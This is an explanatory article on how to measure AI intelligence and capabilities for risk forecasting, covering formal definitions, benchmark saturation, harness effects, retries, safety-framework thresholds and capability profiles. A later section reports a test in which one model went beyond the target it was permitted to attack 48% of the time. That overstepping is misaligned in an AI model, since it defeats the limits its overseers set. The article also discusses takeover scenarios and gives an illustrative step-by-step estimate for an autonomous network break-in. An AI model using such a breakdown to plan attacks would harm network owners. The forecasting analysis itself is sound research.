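# How to measure AI intelligence levels for forecasting

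## What a forecast needs from a measure of intelligence

Measuring machine intelligence for forecasting means quantifying what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, so that people can estimate what later systems will be able to do and when. The idea borrows from psychology. Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from 30 short everyday tasks for children, and later tests descended from it give stable scores that predict school results well (Legg and Hutter, 2007, *Universal Intelligence*). There is no such settled test for machines, which differ from one another far more than people do, and researchers still disagree about what one should measure.

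A risk forecaster wants to know what AI systems will be able to do, by what date, and how confident to be in the answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the problem into how much computing power will exist at a given time and what abilities it will produce. According to the report, computing power is easier to forecast because it has grown steadily for a decade or more. The report multiplies yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar (about 1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times) to get roughly tenfold growth a year. Ability is harder to forecast because someone has to choose how to measure it before anyone can extend a trend.

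A measure of intelligence used in a forecast needs to specify what it measures. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, compares loose talk of intelligence to saying "it moved 5" without specifying metres or feet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds the same gap in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort are meant. A forecaster who doesn't specify these can't check later whether the forecast came true.

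The measure also has to mean the same thing in 2030 as it does in 2026. IQ is a poor model for this because psychologists set it so that the average of some population is 100. Legg and Hutter point out that this doesn't work for machines, since one machine can outperform another by orders of magnitude and the population keeps changing as technology advances. Comparisons with people also change over time, because people get better at tasks as their tools improve. To avoid this, Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010.

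Finally, forecasters have to be able to connect the number to consequences. A forecast that some score will double by 2028 is of little use to a hospital unless someone can say what a system with the doubled score could do to the hospital's network.

### Reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter started from a large collection of existing definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

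Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent: anything that takes in a history of observations and rewards and picks a next action. It could be a program, or a person pushing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
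- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.
- Υ is the resulting score.

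The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58, but nobody considers 58 the more intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure should, on average, reward agents for favoring simple explanations.

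Nobody can compute Υ. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general method for telling which programs run forever. The set E is also infinite, so a real test could only sample from it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute and acknowledged that getting from the definition to a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defend the measure by distinguishing a definition from a test. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing some fixed list of tests, anyone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then improve the tests.

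That seems right for theory, and the measure is also attractive for forecasting because it is a single absolute number that does not change when other machines improve. But its weights cause problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that any such sum assumes that performances in different environments are comparable. The weights also suit risk forecasting poorly, because they depend on program length, which has nothing to do with harm. Υ gives a trivial guessing game far more weight than a company's computer network. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that they do not use the score literally but take from it the idea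 that intelligence lies on a continuum with a theoretical upper end.

### Efficiency in learning

A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so skill at chess is evidence of a more general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a program. As Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Schematically, each task contributes

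skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in during training. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in training. A task that rote repetition can solve scores 0 and contributes nothing. All else equal, a system that reaches the same skill with half the priors and experience scores twice as high. Chollet averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each task by how much the person measuring values it.

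The exact quantities are again defined in terms of shortest programs, so in practice researchers need a stand-in. Chollet built one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that require only knowledge he considers innate in humans, such as a sense of objects and small numbers. He does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one.

Researchers are still proposing new definitions of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges six existing definitions by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity) and proposes defining intelligence, in both humans and machines, as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead leaves out goals and measures the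 computational capacity behind them, while acknowledging that no consensus definition exists. Either might turn out to be the better concept, but a new definition has no record of past values for a forecaster to extend.

### Success on tasks

The remaining option is to measure capability instead of intelligence. A capability is what a system can do on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions and at a stated success rate. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formal definition. The tester fixes a range of questions, a range of ways to prompt the system, a metric and a baseline. The system has the capability if its average result stays significantly above the baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper also distinguishes absent capabilities, which only further training could supply, from latent ones, which the right prompt would bring out. Testers call bringing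 them out elicitation, and it includes the tools, budget and retries they allow as well as the prompts. A system may therefore fail a test only because the elicitation was poor.

These definitions can rank the same two systems differently. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, with a very simple learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did next and what reward followed. Nine times in ten the program repeats the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It ranks above Deep Blue on universal intelligence because it earns a little reward in almost every environment, while Deep Blue earns reward only in chess, which carries a small weight. Deep Blue ranks higher on success at chess, where the learning program would lose because it would hardly ever meet the same position twice. Both would probably score near the bottom on Chollet's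 formula, Deep Blue because its engineers built the skill in, and the learning program because a table of past situations doesn't help in a new one.

The same disagreement affects how current systems are judged. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that today's models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most mental work) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that a definition based on task performance supported the claim, one based on learning efficiency did not, and an economic definition could not settle it without data on machines replacing workers. He did the scoring alone, and nobody has repeated it independently. But he argues persuasively that the rival definitions "are three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one.

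Forecasters have good reason to work mostly with capability. Testers can measure it now and again next year, and it is the measure most directly tied to harm. CeSIA argues that a system able to deceive or manipulate people poses the same risk whether it does so through "true intelligence" or sophisticated pattern matching. Even Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure when all that matters is doing the task as specified. This applies to cyberattacks, where the harm to the victim doesn't depend on how the attacker learned.

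Measures of capability mainly leave out the ability to learn new things. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who played Deep Blue, would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. Their results under the old rules would not reveal this difference. Genewein and colleagues make a related point that universal intelligence applies to a learning algorithm, which is comparable to the design and training method behind a model rather than to the finished model. A forecaster who tracks only the results of finished models may miss one that can learn an untested job in a week, and may mistake gains from a developer's spending on training data for a general advance. Aguilera Briones also observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim often chooses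 the tasks.

Task-based tests can close part of this gap. A tester can give a system an unfamiliar job to learn within a fixed budget and record how often it succeeds. Keeping the job unfamiliar is difficult, since a published task can end up in the next model's training data.

### Benchmarks, scores and saturation

Most evidence on capability comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. Chollet credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, because they are cheap to run, reproducible and the same for everyone. Forecasters mainly watch the scores of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

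A benchmark score reported as a percentage cannot pass 100, and the benchmark can stop separating the top models before they reach it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models statistically and those models are close to the highest result observed on it. The paper calls it stagnation when the top models tie well below the ceiling. A benchmark on which models have reached human level is not saturated if it still separates them. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used benchmarks, and 29 showed high or very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A benchmark's age explained little of its saturation. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those under two, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

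MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, is a typical example of a saturated test. Several frontier models have scored above 90 on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a result. Developers can also drop a test because of its cost or an unflattering result, so a missing score does not prove saturation. A plot of MMLU scores over time would now be flat because of the exam's limits, not the models'. The usual remedy is a harder exam, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that writing and checking new tasks takes so much time and money that test-makers struggle to keep pace. Each replacement also starts a new scale, while a forecast needs scores that are comparable over time.

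Forecasters build three things from such scores. A capability profile records a system's level in each of several domains, or groups of related tasks. It keeps the levels separate because AI systems are often jagged, meaning far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A capability curve tracks the level in one domain over time. A distribution over curves assigns a probability to each of a set of possible curves instead of giving a single best guess. Genewein and colleagues likewise recommend maintaining several quantitative models and revising them often, because a median forecast may give a decision-maker very little information when growth compounds. A quantity that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, and one that quadruples grows 1,024-fold, but a year or two of noisy data may not be enough to tell the two rates apart.

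## Starting from the risk: why a single maximum is not enough

A forecaster who asks how intelligent the most capable AI will be in 2030 could be asking about any of three quantities:

- The best-domain score is a system's result in whatever kind of task it does best.
- The best-elicited result is what a system achieves on a stated task under the most favourable elicitation.
- The ceiling is the highest level that any machine could ever reach.

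A chess engine's rating is a best-domain score, and a benchmark record is usually a best-elicited result. When people argue about whether a machine could be as far above humans as humans are above ants, they are arguing about the ceiling.

### The best domain

Most jobs that matter for risk combine several kinds of work. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes how a complex task breaks down into smaller and smaller subtasks, until each is simple enough for a single intuitive step. When the steps draw on different abilities, a system's best ability covers only some of them.

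Suppose system A succeeds at 95% of tasks in one domain and 20% in another, while system B succeeds at 80% in both. A has the higher best-domain score. On a job that needs one step of each kind, and if the steps are independent, the chances of success are

A: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%  
B: 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%

Independence is a strong assumption, since a hard job may be hard in both parts, but B still ranks above A without it. A has to complete the step it is bad at, which it does only 20% of the time, so it finishes the job at most 20% of the time. B fails each step 20% of the time, so it fails the job at most 40% of the time and succeeds at least 60%.

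A does better than B on other jobs. If all five steps of a job fall in A's strong domain, A succeeds 77% of the time and B only 33%. If a skilled person takes over the step that A is bad at, and never fails at it, A's success rate returns to 95%, compared with 80% for B. So the best-domain score is useful only if the forecaster knows what the job consists of and who else is working on it.

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that, because AI progress has been so uneven, the first society-wide risks should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Forecasting these risks therefore requires a system's score in the dangerous area, which may not be its highest. Two systems can have the same maximum score when one excels at chess and the other at breaking into computers.

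Abilities tend to rise together, which is a better defence of the single score. *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* recommends dropping the word "intelligence", but it also predicts that planning, scientific research and deception will develop in step. A commenter on it worries that talk of separate capabilities might lead people to think developers can simply choose not to build the dangerous ones. The research institute Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores correlate strongly even across nominally different domains, but its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether a common factor explains this or whether companies just work on every domain before each release. Either way, a high score in one domain is a good reason to test the others but a poor substitute for testing them, because a job like the one above depends on an ability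 that doesn't follow the pattern. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly concludes that an excellent IQ test result doesn't warrant assuming broad ability, and that a few absurd errors don't disprove it.

### The best elicitation

In July 2026 OpenAI described what looked like an extreme case of system A. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles in which the player explores unfamiliar two-dimensional games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

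Much of the weakness came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's staff let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The score, which compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

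OpenAI obviously prefers the higher figure. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since added a harness with the same two features, the Provider Adapter, and reports its results next to those from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that followed in September 2026. They appeared on the same day and cover the same semi-private set of games:

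| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same benchmark, across different harnesses and reasoning effort settings. The run with the best score cost about $19,000, less than any of the Standard runs, which ranged from $26,000 to $50,000. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

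The two columns measure different things, so neither is the true score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models through the same minimal interface, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. The Standard column is more useful for tracking progress from model to model, while the Provider Adapter column is more useful for estimating what a well-equipped user could do this year.

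Comparing scores across the two columns is misleading. According to The Next Web, which also printed it, the comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That makes Astra look nearly thirteen times better, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's lead was about eightfold. A forecaster also can't correct for the harness with a fixed factor. The memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, while changing the harness multiplied Astra's score on the semi-private ones by only 1.6, partly because a score can't exceed 100%.

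Older data have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that in the results Epoch AI collects from outside sources, different models were generally not run with the same scaffold (roughly, the harness). A curve through the best results on such a benchmark will mix improvements in models with improvements in harnesses.

Testers only ever observe the best result so far, which is a lower bound on the best-elicited result. Sol's low score stood until someone changed two settings. Spending more might also raise a result, but it isn't clear by how much. Epoch AI lists the returns to longer thinking as an open question and says that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best. If every tenfold increase in budget added ten percentage points, going from 40% to 70% would cost a thousand times as much. The returns may also differ by domain,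 with steady gains where answers are easy to check and a plateau where they aren't.

Expensive results are still worth recording because prices fall, so a best result at a very high budget can give early warning of what ordinary users may soon be able to do. Epoch AI also points out that even careful elicitation would miss something if a system can improve at a task by repeating it, because tests before release would then not set an upper limit on what it can do after release. Epoch AI looks for this by having models play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly, and so far the models have learned little or nothing from doing so.

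### The highest possible level

Much of the argument about the ceiling has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning. One post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, claims that an "IQ 3000" may be physically out of reach even for a civilization that uses all the energy its star puts out.

Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, make the more useful point that the ceiling depends on the task. A machine might do little better than people because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no amount of intelligence helps much. Their main examples of hard tasks come from chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than guessing from the local historical climate.

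*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes the finding that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine collisions, because 5⁹ is almost two million.

The same post nevertheless argues that such limits wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post agree. One observes that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it. Another imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed, and says it would not be omniscient but would certainly be far above us. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* makes a similar argument on the website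 of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that intelligence isn't one quantity and that progress can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, but argues that there is no reason for these to fall close to the human range.

These replies seem right to me that some tasks have low ceilings and that machines could far exceed people on many others, but a forecaster can accept both points and still not know when a harm will become possible. Suppose capability in some domain follows an S-shaped curve, starting at 1 and roughly doubling each year until it nears its ceiling, and that a certain harm becomes possible at level 30. With a ceiling of 1,000, capability reaches 30 after 4.95 years. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to 1,000,000, shortens that to 4.91 years, a difference of about two weeks.

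If the ceiling is as low as 40, capability takes nearly seven years to reach 30, and if the ceiling is below 30, capability never reaches it. So an argument like Heninger and Johnson's can help a forecaster when it shows that a particular harm depends on a task with a low ceiling. For example, chaos in the brain might rule out a plan that required forecasting one person's behaviour months ahead.

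The ceiling also matters for how bad things could get. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, explains that people care about the room above human ability mainly because of takeover scenarios, in which an AI tries to take control from humanity. If people are far below the ceiling on many important skills, they would be at a serious disadvantage. But the danger might begin much lower down. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says it could come from exceptionally high intelligence or from highly destructive ideas that minds only mildly beyond our own could reach. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence could be very smart, but it also says that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. The forecaster then needs to know which dimensions, and knowing the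 ceiling doesn't help with that.

A dispute about whether machines could have thoughts that people never could ended similarly. DragonGod doubted it in *Why do people think humans are stupid?*, arguing that the human brain is already a universal learner. One commenter replied that he had no idea, and that the question wasn't important for AI risk or any other practical purpose he could think of.

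### Retries and reliability

There is one setting in which a maximum is the right thing to look at. An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

If a company gave the same system ten jobs at the same success rate and didn't check the results, all ten would be right about six times in a million. Even at 95% per job, a hundred jobs would all be right less than 1% of the time. Misuse risk therefore depends on the best result, while the usefulness and safety of unattended work depend on reliability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* puts steering an aircraft near one extreme, where only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, and scientific breakthroughs near the other, where any success rate at all could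 be transformative.

The 97% depends on assumptions that often fail. Attempts aren't independent if the system lacks something it needs. Suppose 30% of targets fall on every attempt and 70% never do. The average success rate is still 30%, but ten attempts on a given target are no more likely to succeed than one, although an attacker who doesn't care which target falls can move on to another. A failed attempt can also alert defenders. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting the attacker shut out, the overall chance of success is only about 46%, even with unlimited attempts. The attacker also has to be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy with a stolen password but hard with an untested chemical recipe.

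It isn't always clear which of the two quantities a published score measures. The programmer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's own results for Astra, including a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). If the four attempts at each problem are independent, the success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. Someone estimating misuse can use the 99.2% more or less directly, but deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised requires the single-attempt rate.

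### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI already sorts risk by domain in its Preparedness Framework, which determines the safeguards a model needs before release. The framework, first published in December 2023, covers areas including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach a threshold in one area and not in the others, and the resulting safeguards can be specific to that area. For example, OpenAI took special precautions over biology in 2025 and over Astra's cyber abilities a year later.

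The highest level is called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that, "with the right tools and access", can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it step by step. This is much closer to a usable forecast question than "superhuman intelligence". The definition specifies the domain, the difficulty of the targets and the degree of independence, and it assumes good elicitation. It doesn't give a success rate, a budget or a number of attempts, and judging by the arithmetic above, those could change the date by a lot.

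In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. A forecaster should therefore distinguish the date a system becomes capable of something from the date its developer says so.

The definitions can change. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. A forecast of when a model will reach "Critical" should therefore quote the definition in force on the day the forecast is made.

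Developers may still add a general threshold to the specific ones. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports a proposal to limit how far future systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI would judge this partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make it easier to hold several companies to one rule, but the proposal apparently does not specify the exact threshold.

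### One risk as a bundle of abilities

A forecaster can go further than the frameworks and write each risk as a bundle of required abilities, each with a level and a reliability. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this. It argues that "human-level" is only a proxy for the thresholds that matter, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to threaten a takeover, and that the proxy gets worse as AI approaches them. By the time an AI reaches human level on every skill that a given harm requires, it will probably be well above human level on some of them. It may still be below human level on many other skills, but those weaknesses wouldn't prevent the harm. A commenter mostly agrees, but defends "human-level AI" as a shorthand that people understand, with the detail left to policy work. That seems fair for general discussion,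 but not for forecasts.

Take a break-in to a company's network that an AI system carries out alone. The levels and numbers here are invented to show the method:

| Required ability | Level | Success rate | Tries | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown flaw | Software that a professional team maintains | 5% per attempt | 100, on the attacker's own copy | 99% |
| Turn the flaw into a working attack | Standard defences switched on | 30% per attempt | 10, on the attacker's own copy | 97% |
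| Move through the network unnoticed | Staff watching for intruders | 98% per step | 10 steps, no retries | 82% |

Multiplying the last column gives a 79% chance that the whole operation succeeds, again if the parts are independent. Halving the system's rate of finding flaws, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers that chance only to 73%, because the attacker can keep searching in private. Reducing the reliability of each step inside the network from 98% to 80% lowers it to about 10%. A forecaster watching this risk would therefore do better to track reliability inside networks than the discovery of new flaws.

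The bundle is complete only when the AI has every ability in it, but a best-domain score would trigger a warning as soon as the AI had the first. The abilities the AI needs also depend on the people involved. If a skilled criminal handles the network and uses the AI only to find and exploit flaws, the AI no longer needs the ability in the hardest row, so it reaches the threshold for misuse before the threshold for carrying out an attack alone.

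In AI research, the part AI can't do limits how much faster the work can go. The essay compares this part to the bottleneck in Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a job. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual pace, research would go at most five times faster. At 95%, the limit would be twenty times. So the bundle for "speeds up AI research fivefold" is considerably smaller than the bundle for "does AI research without people". The essay suggests watching for the point at which AI brings full automation within reach, which could come well before full automation itself.

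The main weakness of a bundle is that its author may list the skills a person would use, which an AI may not need. Chess programs beat the best grandmasters through sheer search, probably while their intuition for the game was still worse. Programs that could beat the best human Go players had a blind spot that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Before those programs existed, a forecaster would have listed the missing skill in each case as a requirement. A careful forecaster therefore writes down several routes to the same harm and treats the threshold as crossed when any one of them is complete.

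Ability is also only part of the risk. A user has to want the harm, or the system has to pursue it unasked, and testers measure that separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra, the more capable attacker, never did.

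## Dividing ability into domains

A forecaster building a capability profile must first choose its domains. The break-in described above needed three abilities, and a different harm would need others. The forecaster can avoid writing a new list for every harm by borrowing the categories psychologists use for people, or by rating tasks according to what they demand. Developers' safety frameworks instead start from the harms.

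### Domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of the psychological approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. Its domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results correlate in people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and build ten domains from the rest.

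Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. The scheme specifies tasks for each ability but has no fixed set of questions, so testers judge by hand whether a system can do them. The published scores cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (new kinds of problem) | 0 | 7 |
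| Working memory (holding and changing information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (keeping what it has just learned) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing any) | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, while the scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't change. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029, even though memory storage has shown no upward trend.

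The total also depends heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth. Within the domains, planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat, and transcribing speech is worth four. These weights would make little sense for someone worried about autonomous cyberattacks. Aguilera Briones credits the scheme with taking its domains from a theory that the scheme's proponents can't revise, but notes that they still choose the weights, the memory conditions and how to combine the scores.

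*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, plus sensorimotor ability, which gets half the weight. A system with no sensorimotor ability therefore could not score above 50%, however well it reasoned. The rule for combining scores matters just as much. GPT-5's average across the ten domains is 57%, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give it zero because its memory score is zero.

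Human categories of ability may not suit machines. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that human tests assume the test-taker is a human adult. The tests are also short, and training data probably includes them or something close to them. A model may then solve a puzzle about other people's beliefs by matching it to puzzles it has seen, but fail on a new one.

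Hendrycks and colleagues argue for testing narrow abilities because a system can complete broader tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. That is a good reason if the question is whether a machine has a human-like mind, but a risk forecast should usually count what a system can do by compensating. For example, a system that keeps good notes may carry out a month-long operation even if it scores zero for memory storage.

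The 2025 AI Capability Indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rely more on expert judgment. They cover nine domains with five levels each, and experts decide which level AI has reached. Experts can weigh evidence from many sources, including in areas where no single test is good enough. But the levels are so coarse that a system can improve a lot without moving up one. A level also describes AI at the date of the experts' evidence, which may be well before publication, so a forecaster should plot it at the date of the evidence.

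### Rating tasks by what they demand

Another approach is to rate how much each test question demands of various abilities, and infer a system's abilities from the questions it answers correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating questions. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover branches of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Zhou and colleagues also record how easily someone could guess the answer, since multiple choice makes a question easier without changing the reasoning it needs.

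The scales start at 0, for no demand, and the published descriptions go up to "5 and above". In one classic puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They call the rated questions the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") battery. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. The rank correlation between their agreed levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales.

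To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot the success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. They point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

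This helps forecasting considerably, because test-makers keep adding harder questions. Each estimate also uses only one model's answers, so testing new models won't change the levels of earlier ones.

The profile can help predict success on a new task. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on the demand ratings for each of 15 language models. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, the statistical models predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods based on the questions' wording. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, in April 2026. The ratings cover only text questions, so the result shows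 that predictions carry over from one benchmark to another but is far from showing that they carry over to a job.

### A profile for the workplace, step by step

Prunty and colleagues adapted the method for employers deciding which work to give to AI. They took 18 abilities from cognitive science, such as planning, language and working memory, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for each. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then separately rated more than 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks.

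The two models barely agreed on attention or on prospective memory (remembering to do what you had planned), so Prunty and colleagues dropped both. On the other 16 abilities, the two models' ratings had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.81. Hard questions tend to require many abilities at once, so it is difficult to tell from a wrong answer which ability was missing. The researchers therefore merged abilities whose ratings rose and fell together across the questions, leaving eight dimensions.

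They then needed a rule for how abilities combine when a system attempts a question. For each ability the question requires, the margin is the system's level minus the level demanded. Prunty and colleagues combine the margins with a formula called soft-min:

z = α − (1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ × margin))

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- α is a constant that makes success more or less likely on every question.
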